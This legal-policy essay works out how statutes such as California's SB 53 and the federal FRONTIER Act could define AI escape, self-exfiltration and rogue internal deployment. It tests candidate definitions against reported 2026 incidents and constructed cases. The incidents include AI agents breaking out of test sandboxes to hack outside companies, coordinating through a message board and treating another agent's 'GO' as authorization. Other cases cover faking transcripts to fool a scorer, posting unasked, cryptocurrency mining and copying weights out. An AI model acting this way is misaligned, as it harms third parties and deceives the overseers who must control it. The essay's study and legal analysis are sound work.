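# Writing a legally enforceable definition of AI self-exfiltration and escape

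## What AI escape means and what a legal definition has to do

AI escape occurs when an artificial intelligence system acts outside the environment its developer confined it to. In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that state laws on AI incident reporting arguably did not oblige OpenAI to tell anyone. Much of that gap results from how the laws are worded. A statute can attach a duty or a penalty to an escape only if it defines what counts as one, and the everyday word covers several different events.

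### Weights, agents and sandboxes

A modern AI model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, which training repeatedly adjusts. After training, the weights are stored like any other file. Running the model, called inference, means loading the weights onto specialised chips and feeding in text to calculate an output.

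Two facts about model weights matter to a lawyer. Anyone with a complete copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's monitoring or permission. Copying the weights also leaves the developer's original in place. Some developers publish their weights, and for these open-weight models, a copy on a stranger's computer is ordinary use of the product.

A model alone only turns inputs into outputs. It becomes an AI agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a web browser, a memory, or a command line for running code. The model produces a command as text, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model as its next input. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times with nobody watching. How far it can reach depends heavily on credentials, the passwords, keys and digital tokens that determine what one computer may do on another. An agent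 that holds an administrator's key can do what the administrator can do, and the machine receiving its commands often has no way to distinguish the agent from the administrator.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to limit what an AI system can reach, for instance by cutting off the internet or blocking certain files. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) proposes a stricter definition that requires a sandbox for testing AI to have working means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. The word may confuse lawyers, because a "regulatory sandbox" is a supervised legal scheme that lets companies try out products on a limited scale.

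### Four events under one name

People use "escape" for at least four things that can go wrong with a model. They differ in where the weights end up, who carries out the act, and whether the developer can still shut the model down.

| Event | Where the weights end up | Who acts | Can the developer stop it by shutting down its own machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts outside its sandbox | Where they were | The agent | Yes, apart from anything it left on other computers |
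| Self-exfiltration | On a machine the developer does not control | The model | No |
| Weight theft | On a machine the developer does not control | A person or outside group | No |
| Unapproved copy inside the data centre | With the developer | Usually the model | Yes, once somebody notices |

The Hugging Face breach belongs in the top row. Arnold and Llerena describe agents that obtained internet access and hacked another company to get the answers to a test, but don't mention any copying of weights.

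Self-exfiltration is the event that most resembles an AI escape in fiction. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the steps in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model copies weights to an outside server, sets up the software needed to run there, and then pays for or steals more computing power to keep going. Anthropic's description also includes a model that copies out a different model's weights, which a statute limited to an AI system copying "itself" would miss. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self Exfiltration* reproduces an early account by Leike, an alignment researcher, of why this event deserves separate treatment. A developer may legally own the model and still have to ask a stranger to switch it off, and the stranger may not answer. The developer also can't be sure that every backup has been found.

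Weight theft has the same physical result as self-exfiltration, but people take the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies adversaries who try to sneak weights out of a data centre while the model stays passive. The line between theft and self-exfiltration is less clear than it looks in the table. Leike points out that a model might copy itself out because it departs from its developer's intent, or because someone inside or outside the company told it to. In the second case, that person is a thief using the model as a tool. A drafter who wants different consequences for theft and self-exfiltration has to say which one the second case is.

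The unapproved copy inside the data centre is the easiest case to overlook, because nothing leaves the company's network. Anthropic calls it a rogue internal deployment, meaning an instance of the model that runs unmonitored, with reduced safeguards, on the developer's own systems. It might have its own chips, or it might be only a program with privileged access to the copy already running, in which case there is no second set of weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a similar term in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". After examining internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR judged that agents there plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small deployments of this kind, though not the means to make them highly robust. A law that defined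 escape as leaving the company's network would not cover these deployments.

### What the definition is for

A definition has no effect until another clause attaches a legal consequence to it. Different clauses could use the same definition to require a developer to report to a state agency, allow a regulator to order a shutdown, set a fine, let an injured company sue for damages, or send somebody to prison. A mistake in applying the definition does much more harm if it leads to a wrongful conviction than if it leads to an unnecessary report, which wastes some staff time.

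Arnold and Llerena apply this reasoning to reporting duties. They argue that a light duty can cover a wide class of events, and that legislators can reserve narrow classes for more burdensome disclosures. They add that reports are meant to produce information. A law that requires a report only after someone has established that the AI system used deception, or that catastrophic risk has materially grown, requires the findings of an investigation before the investigation starts. I see no good defense of narrow reporting laws against this objection, at least while a report consists of little more than a date and a short summary.

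American constitutional law requires that people be able to tell what the law forbids before they act, a basic principle called fair notice. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), quoted in Middle Tennessee State University's guide to the doctrine, the Supreme Court required a criminal statute to be definite enough that "ordinary people can understand what conduct is prohibited", and to be written so that it does not encourage arbitrary enforcement. A statute that fails this test is void for vagueness. *Vagueness as Impossibility* separates the two concerns behind the rule, which are that citizens have no warning and that a vague statute hands the legislature's job to police, prosecutors, judges and juries. The second concern matters a great deal for AI, because a phrase like "loss of control" would leave a prosecutor to decide, after the event, which of a company's many malfunctions had been a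 crime.

Courts demand more clarity from some laws than from others. In *Village of Hoffman Estates et al. v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court let stand a village ordinance that required shops to hold a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", though the wording was not very precise. As Rice explains in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, the framework applies strict review to criminal laws and laws that threaten to inhibit constitutional rights, and gives more room to civil laws, economic regulation and laws that require proof of a guilty state of mind. An earlier decision, *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), had already said of narrow business regulation, in a line McCarl quotes, that "greater leeway is allowed". In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an ordinance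 against loitering. The lead opinion stressed that the ordinance was a criminal law with no mental element, unlike a rule that merely regulates business.

Rice calls these categories blunt, and they do not settle every case, but they give a drafter some guidance. A reporting duty that falls only on large AI developers, who employ lawyers to read it, can include some open-ended language. A clause that could imprison an engineer must avoid such language, and it is easier to defend if it requires proof of what the engineer knew or intended. If a bill uses one definition for both purposes, the whole definition has to meet the stricter standard.

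One of two mistakes drafters make is to write a definition that covers too much. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) summarises a 2025 US Senate bill whose "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that writes 600 words when the user asked for 500. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) criticises the phrase "loss of control" in general for the same reason, since it technically covers a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails. If every such event had to be reported, the agency receiving the reports would soon stop reading them.

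A definition can also catch too little. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves "loss of control scenario" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it is narrow, which is sensible for planning the response to a catastrophe. But the definition would be close to useless as the trigger for an incident report, since by the time an event qualified there might be little left for a regulator to do. Both this definition and the broader one suit some purposes and not others.

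### What a definition has to settle

However a legislature words it, a definition of escape has to answer seven questions.

1. What must the developer keep in? It could be the weights, a single running agent, or the whole AI system, meaning the model together with the software around it. The July breach involved several agents on two models, so even "the model", in the singular, would have caused trouble.
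2. Where is the boundary? *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which deals with how insurers reconstruct losses that involve AI, does not accept a written policy or an instruction to the model as a boundary if the system's tools or credentials still allow the forbidden act. A statute could follow that rule, or it could decide that a clear instruction is enough.
3. Which act crosses it? Candidates include sending a message out, logging in with somebody else's credentials, starting a program on another machine and copying a file. The drafter also has to decide about attempts that fail.
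4. Who could have permitted the act? There may be more than one answer. OpenAI could have given its agents access to the internet, but only Hugging Face could have let them into Hugging Face's systems.
5. Whose state of mind counts? *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that public debate increasingly describes the cyber capabilities of AI in terms of machine intent, rather than the intent of the human who owns the system. Courts have long practice in proving what a person knew or meant. They have none with a model.
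6. Does harm have to follow? Of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under the California, New York and Illinois laws, three require actual harm, according to Arnold and Llerena, who would make model theft and loss of control reportable without any.
7. Which events does the law leave out? Testers regularly order agents to try to break out, and nobody wants to punish them for it. But the July breach also happened during a test, and a blanket exclusion for testing would have removed it.

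The answers depend on one another. For example, if the boundary is purely technical, there is less to decide about who gave permission, because the machine's settings already record most of the answer. But permission becomes the parties' main dispute if instructions count as a boundary.

### Four tests for the wording

Four criteria help in comparing sets of answers. The first is coverage, meaning how many of the events that worry the legislature the definition includes. The second is precision, meaning how well the definition excludes everything else. Precision includes fair notice, since a developer has to be able to tell in advance which events the definition covers.

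A definition is provable if an outsider, such as a regulator or a court, could establish each of its elements from evidence that normally survives. A network log can support the claim that an agent copied a file to a particular address, but not the claim that it meant to deceive its developer. Arnold and Llerena expect proving such intent to be a problem under existing laws.

A definition resists gaming if a company cannot shrink its duties by changing its paperwork without changing its conduct. If the boundary is whatever the developer has written down, a developer that writes down very little has very little to breach. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar incentive to do risk assessments badly or not at all when a duty to report arises only from an assessment and no law sets a minimum standard for assessments.

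No wording is likely to do best on all four. A closed list of technical acts is precise and fairly easy to prove, but a future agent may escape by a method that isn't on the list, and a company can use the list to work out what the definition doesn't cover.

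## The incidents of 2026 and eight cases for testing a definition

A drafter can test a definition against four real incidents and four constructed cases. No one has reported that a model's weights left the developer's control in any of the real incidents, so the constructed cases include that event and some activities that look like it. The same facts matter legally in all eight: what people told the AI system, what boundary existed, what the system crossed, whether weights moved, whether the system hid anything, and who suffered harm.

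### Case A: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July breach happened while OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to see the models' full ability.

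Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions allowed agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve that way, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

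OpenAI had set two boundaries. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public statement and the updates to it that the test environment had no direct internet connection and that agents could install software packages only through an internal service. OpenAI also meant to isolate agents working on different tasks from one another. The agents got past this second boundary by leaving one another messages inside the package service, using only the access OpenAI had given them to install packages. To reach the internet, they needed a previously unknown flaw in the same service.

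By any ordinary standard, agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services, and used two of those accounts only to read data.

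Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that, after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His statement was about the company's intent and did not address the agents' conduct.

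The later accounts don't describe any copying of weights either. OpenAI reported that it had locked down the weights of the internal model's family by 23 July, then found one more saved version and shut it down on 29 July. Although every copy was on its own machines, the company needed more than a week to account for them all.

It is hard to say when the escape happened. OpenAI's investigation found that agents first obtained unapproved internet access on 26 May, during training. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the package service. They reached the internet again on 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt that service, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. A law that gives a developer 15 days to report "an escape" would need to specify whether this was one event or several, and whether the period starts when the agents act or when somebody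 notices.

Some agents considered whether they had permission in the reasoning they wrote as they worked. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes others that declined to take part because they judged the hacking unethical. Another agent hesitated, then went ahead when a second agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorization even though no human had given any. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did.

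Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public reports whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. METR found mixed evidence. At least a fifth of the agents in its sample showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials, making a transcript show false output or a command the agent had not run. They did this to fool an automated scorer that they expected to check the transcripts, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

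Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to evade people. The clearest were bland, false descriptions on malicious material they submitted to Hugging Face. The common summary that a thousand agents tried to hide their conduct is therefore too strong. A statute that mentions deceiving "the developer" would have to specify whether deceiving the developer's software counts.

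The two August reports disagree about whether tampering affected the records, which would matter in court. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied to it. METR's counts are estimates because its investigators had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators acknowledge that those agents could have misled them. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information.

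### Case B: Anthropic's models and the open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published the results of a search through its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. A longer assessment in September added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

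All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each prompt contained a fictional scenario, a target machine, and a statement that the model had no internet access. The statement was false because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Unlike the agents in case A, the model did not have to defeat a technical barrier. The only barrier was the statement about internet access, which described the environment but did not forbid anything.

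The models interpreted this differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts, believing it was working on a replica of the internet, and stopped once it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database, while repeatedly writing that none of this was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

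In July Anthropic called these events closer to operational failures because the models seemed to think their targets were simulated. It withdrew that view in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model largely carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. If liability had depended on what the model knew, the company's best account of its own case would have changed within weeks, even though the underlying logs were the same.

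Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and no sign that the models coordinated with one another. It has not reported any movement of weights.

By contrast, a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, involved authorized internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 this access, so the problem was only the unauthorized actions the model then took online. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

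### Case C: the email from the sandbox

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes the best-known escape of the year and legally the oddest. Anthropic had instructed an earlier version of the model to get past the network restrictions of a secured sandbox and contact a researcher, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613*. The researcher was eating a sandwich in a park when the model's email arrived unexpectedly.

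Futurism reported that at the end of the test, the model also posted about its exploit on several public but hard-to-find websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Its weights were on a separate system, and the model did not show that it could reach them. Anthropic observed rare attempts at concealment in other episodes during its testing, but not in this one.

So case C has to be split into the exit and the posts. The exit was an instructed act of safety testing, but the posts are harder to classify. Carrying out Anthropic's instruction required some kind of outside connection, but the instruction didn't mention publishing anything. Whether the posts crossed a boundary depends on how broadly one reads the permission.

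### Case D: the cryptocurrency miner

The oldest of the four incidents happened while a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, an agent model, by letting it run code and rewarding it for completed tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper that introduced ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a series of alarms about the team's training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but then matched the times of the alarms to episodes in which the agent had been running code.

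The agent had opened a connection from a training machine to an outside server, of a kind that allows remote access to the machine. It had also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It did both without being prompted to. The developers don't report that the agent copied any weights, identify an outside victim, or establish that the agent was trying to hide. They describe harm only to themselves, in lost computing power, higher costs and legal exposure. The paper is long but covers the incident only briefly, so far fewer facts are available than for cases A and B.

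### The objection that these were security failures

Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, the law professor Kate Klonick denied in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the lesson of case A is that AI went rogue. She warned that self-serving hype "steers regulators toward the wrong fixes". The worry is that talk of a rogue machine draws attention away from ordinary security failures and the company responsible for them.

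Much of what OpenAI has published since then supports this. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. When agent activity caused an outage of the package service on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

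Klonick is also right to be suspicious of the companies' language. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented" and a "warning shot", and a company that sells AI models can benefit from stories about how capable they are.

But weak security explains only how the agents got out, not why they then attacked somebody. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. The faulty environment was the same for all of them, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation predicts real behaviour, though the gap is large. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers could cut its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so a model's behaviour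 also depends partly on choices the developer makes after training.

A statute can define escape without settling this argument, by describing the event and leaving fault to other clauses. A legislature could require many of the fixes that Klonick's objection points towards, such as isolated networks and a duty to act on alarms, without defining escape. Excluding events that poor security made possible from the definition would be a mistake, because it would remove case B entirely and the developer with the weakest sandbox would have the fewest escapes to report.

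### Four constructed cases

The remaining cases are inventions. Each isolates a feature that the real incidents lack or mix with others.

In case E, a developer assigns an agent to speed up the software that runs its model. The agent may read the weights, but its instructions forbid moving them and the network blocks large outgoing transfers. The agent bypasses the block and copies the complete weights to an outside server it has rented. The developer finds out a week later and can't establish whether anyone has run the copy or whether there are others.

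In case F, an outsider uses an engineer's stolen password to copy the same weights to a private server. The model takes no part.

In Case G, an AI operations agent manages computing jobs in a developer's data centre. Its valid credentials let it start any model there, but a written rule requires an engineer to approve each new deployment. The agent starts a second copy of the model without asking and leaves the monitoring off. It defeats no technical control, and the weights stay inside the building.

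In case H, an engineer tells the same operations agent to back up the weights to an account the developer rents from an outside cloud company. The agent does exactly this. The developer holds the keys to the account and can delete the backup at any time.

Cases E and H have clear answers. A definition of AI escape should include E, since covering such cases is its main purpose, and exclude H, so that routine maintenance isn't treated as an emergency. Case F is as dangerous as E, but the law already covers it as theft. Case G is the hardest to draft for, because the agent used its own credentials on its employer's machines, yet the developer still ended up with an unmonitored model that nobody had approved.

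| Case | What people told the AI | Boundary | What happened | Did weights leave the developer's control? | Concealment | Who suffered harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. OpenAI and Hugging Face (real) | Use only the intended flaw | No direct internet access; agents isolated from one another | Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | None reported | Some false records, aimed at an automated scorer; little sign of hiding from people | Hugging Face, holders of outside accounts, OpenAI |
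| B. Anthropic's four incidents (real) | You have no internet access | The prompt only; the connection was open | Models entered real organisations' systems | None reported | None found | Several outside organisations |
| C. Mythos Preview's email (real) | Get out and contact a researcher | Restricted network | The model got out as instructed, then posted about its exploit unasked | No | None reported in this test | Nobody, as far as is known |
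| D. ROME (real) | Training tasks that did not call for mining or an outside connection | Training sandbox and firewall | The agent connected to an outside server and mined cryptocurrency | None reported | Not established | The developer |
| E. Self-exfiltration (constructed) | Do not move the weights | Instruction and a block on large transfers | The agent copied the weights to an outside server | Yes | None, but a week passed before discovery | The developer; others if somebody runs the copy |
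| F. Theft (constructed) | Nothing relevant | Password protection | A person copied the weights | Yes | By the thief | The developer; others if somebody runs the copy |
| G. Unapproved internal copy (constructed) | Get approval for each deployment | Written rule only | The agent started an unmonitored copy with valid credentials | No | Monitoring left off | Nobody yet |
| H. Instructed backup (constructed) | Back up the weights to an outside cloud | None crossed | The agent made the backup | No, though they left its building | None | Nobody |

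## What current laws and bills say

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not clearly require developers to report any of the eight cases. A bill that reached Congress in July 2026 would require reports of at least two of them, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers names self-exfiltration. Most of the difference comes from a few words about whether someone must be hurt before a report is required and what counts as losing control.

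### The definition three states share

By October 2026, California had enacted SB 53, New York the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws give the same definition of a "critical safety incident", the event a developer must report, so California's wording represents all three.

SB 53 covers only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The model doesn't have to be released, so an internal research model like the one in case A can qualify. A smaller model is excluded regardless of what it does, so if ROME, the agent in case D, was trained with fewer operations, the law would not cover its cryptocurrency mining.

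A critical safety incident is any one of four things:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model", if it causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

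The clause on weights is the only one that mentions exfiltration, and in one respect it is well drafted. It names no actor, so it covers both the thief in case F and the agent in case E. It also covers a model that copies out a different model's weights, and it applies to a model that copied weights on an outsider's orders without anyone having to decide whether the model was a culprit or a tool. The word "unauthorized" excludes the backup in case H, which an engineer ordered.

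However, SB 53 does not define "unauthorized" or "exfiltration", so it is unclear how it applies to case G. When the agent in that case loaded the weights for an unapproved copy, it may have accessed them without authorization, or it may have had authorized access through valid credentials and broken a workplace rule. American courts have disagreed over this distinction for decades in cases about human employees.

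The injury condition undermines much of this good drafting. In case E, state law doesn't require the developer to report that the weights were copied until somebody suffers bodily injury, and even then someone has to trace the injury to a copy that the developer can't observe. If whoever ran the copy used it only to steal from bank accounts, this clause would never apply, regardless of the amount stolen.

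The catastrophic-risk clause does cover financial loss, but only on an enormous scale. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to one of two results in a single incident. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

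- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The last item is the closest SB 53 comes to describing an escape. But the law treats evading control as one way a catastrophe might happen, not as a reportable event in itself. If a model evaded its developer's control and did $900 million of damage, the damage would fall short of the billion-dollar threshold. The law counts intangible property, so stolen data and code can contribute to that total, but its definitions give no method for pricing a stolen copy when the owner still has the original.

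SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Agents always act through other software, so a developer might invoke this exclusion after a breach. That argument would be weak in case A, where the models chose the commands.

Legislators in California and New York had considered broader wording. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, listed "escape of the model weights" next to theft. So did the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025. Both also listed a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested. Neither bill required injury, but both required the event to increase the risk of mass casualties or very large losses. Given evidence of that increased risk, the weights clause would have covered cases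 E and F, and the clause on autonomous behaviour would have fit case A much better than anything in the present laws does.

### Case A under the state definition

Arnold and Llerena analyzed the definition in July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure. They set aside three of the four clauses because nobody had died or been injured and nothing suggested a billion dollars of damage. They divided the remaining clause, on deception, into three elements.

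Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, since they had tried to complete OpenAI's evaluation with stolen information. But they also suggested that the agents may have "simply used all available means of solving the task". They thought the exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit attacks on specific software in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk seemed hardest to establish, since the breach had caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far less than the mass harm described in the statute. With all three elements uncertain, they concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

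Their analysis predates the August findings from METR and OpenAI, which strengthen the argument on deception. Some agents had falsified the records of their own actions, and a false transcript is a deceptive technique by any ordinary standard. A company learns what its agents are doing only through its staff and its software, so it would not be very persuasive for OpenAI to object that the agents were trying to fool scoring software and not the company.

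A better objection is that the scorer did not exist. SB 53 refers to a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls or monitoring. The phrase could mean either "with the aim of subverting" or "with the result of subverting". Under the first reading, a failed attempt against an imaginary scorer is enough, but a regulator must prove the model's aim. The evidence would be the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic's reversal over Mythos 5 in case B shows how risky it is to infer a model's beliefs from its own words. Under the second reading, the regulator must show that the deception caused a real control or monitor to fail. OpenAI and METR disagree about whether the tampering affected the transcripts at all.

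Most of the conduct that worried people in case A involved no deception of this kind. The agents reached the internet by exploiting a software flaw, which does not require telling anyone anything false. If every exploit counted as deceiving a computer, nearly all hacking would be deception and the word would add nothing to the definition. So the best evidence that the episode was reportable is the agents' doctored transcripts, which were a minor part of it.

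The later evidence also weakens any defence based on the evaluation exception, because agents first reached the internet during training rather than in an evaluation. To rely on that episode, a regulator would still have to show that agents were already deceiving OpenAI.

The argument on catastrophic risk is somewhat stronger than it was in July, because of the number of agents involved and their later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe. But under the statute, the manner of the deception must demonstrate the increased risk, and a faked test result is poor evidence that a model could kill 50 people. The law also gives no baseline for "increased". A regulator might compare the incident with an earlier model or with the developer's last risk assessment. If the assessment is the baseline, a developer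 that had already rated its model as extremely dangerous could argue that a breach demonstrated no increase in risk.

Based on the evidence now public, Case A therefore probably meets the deception element, but whether it meets the risk element remains doubtful. A cautious lawyer might have told OpenAI to file a report anyway, since filing takes so little effort. A state attorney general would have struggled to prove that not filing broke the law, especially in July, before METR's investigation.

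The other cases are easier to decide. In case B, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and nobody was injured. In case C, a test called for the exit, and the model publicized it in posts. Nobody has established deception in case D. Cases E and F fail because nobody has been hurt. In case G, the agent subverted the monitoring by leaving it off, but it didn't lie unless a court treats silence as a lie. Nothing went wrong in case H.

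Arnold and Llerena would let loss of control or deception trigger a report, but would not require either one. They suggest basing the duty to report on how much the government or the public would learn from an event. Their candidate criteria are whether the information is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and cyberattack, or reveals a safety or security failure. The failure criterion would easily cover cases A and B, because the test environments failed in both. "Unexpected" is a weaker criterion for a statute, since a developer could avoid reporting by predicting everything in advance. Arnold and Llerena also want to give an agency narrow power to refine the categories by regulation. This would help because an agency can act faster than a legislature to replace a criterion that companies have learned to get around.

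### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, reached the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and names Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan first among its sponsors. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts the four state clauses but removes the injury condition from two of them. Unauthorized exfiltration of a frontier model's weights would be a critical safety incident even if it injured no one. So would "Loss of control of such model", which is the entire third clause.

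The first deletion is a clear improvement. It makes cases E and F reportable while a report might still help someone, and case H is still excluded because the copying was authorized. The requirement remains simple to apply because a developer can usually establish that weights have left without knowing who took them or why.

The second deletion creates a problem because none of the 22 numbered entries in the House bill's definitions section defines "loss of control". The state laws don't define it either, but they also have an injury condition, so a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails without hurting anybody is not a critical safety incident in California. The federal bill relies on the undefined phrase alone to separate serious events from trivial ones.

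Whether OpenAI lost control in case A depends on which meaning of "loss of control" is used. Under the narrow meaning in the *International AI Safety Report*, it had not, because it could have shut down its own machines at any time during the breach. Under the looser meaning in the 2025 Senate bill, which includes operating beyond an intended scope, it had lost control by 26 May. The results are the same for case B and for the unmonitored copy in case G.

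Congresswoman Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, clearly thought that it covered such events. In a statement that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published with the bill, Houchin described an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The July text would have required OpenAI to report the incident only if it fell under the undefined phrase or under a deception clause with the same obstacles as California's.

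A regulator might also rely on the word "access" in the weights clause. If the research cluster that agents took over on 19 July held weights that an administrator could read, the regulator could call the takeover unauthorized access to weights, even though no agent copied any. But the published accounts don't establish what the agents could read there, and a clause that covers access without copying would need a clear rule on whether being able to open a file counts as access.

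A regulator might be able to supply the missing definition of loss of control, but the July text makes that unnecessarily hard. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and list the regulations that this official must or may issue. These cover developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of outside auditors, the format of reports and the size thresholds for coverage, but not the definition of loss of control. The most relevant power is setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must explain how a developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An Under Secretary could use that power to specify warning signs that developers must look for. A company that disagreed could go to court, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A sentence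 expressly authorizing the Under Secretary to define the term would put the agency in a much stronger position in court.

The draft has other inconsistencies. It requires developers to secure "nonpublic model weights" against unauthorized "modification or transfer", but the incident clause omits "nonpublic" and refers to "exfiltration". Someone might therefore argue that breaching the licence on a published model involves unauthorized access to its weights, even though anybody can download them. The definition of "frontier developer" also refers to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions are numbered, not lettered. A court would probably read this as the twelfth definition, but companies shouldn't have to go to court to settle it.

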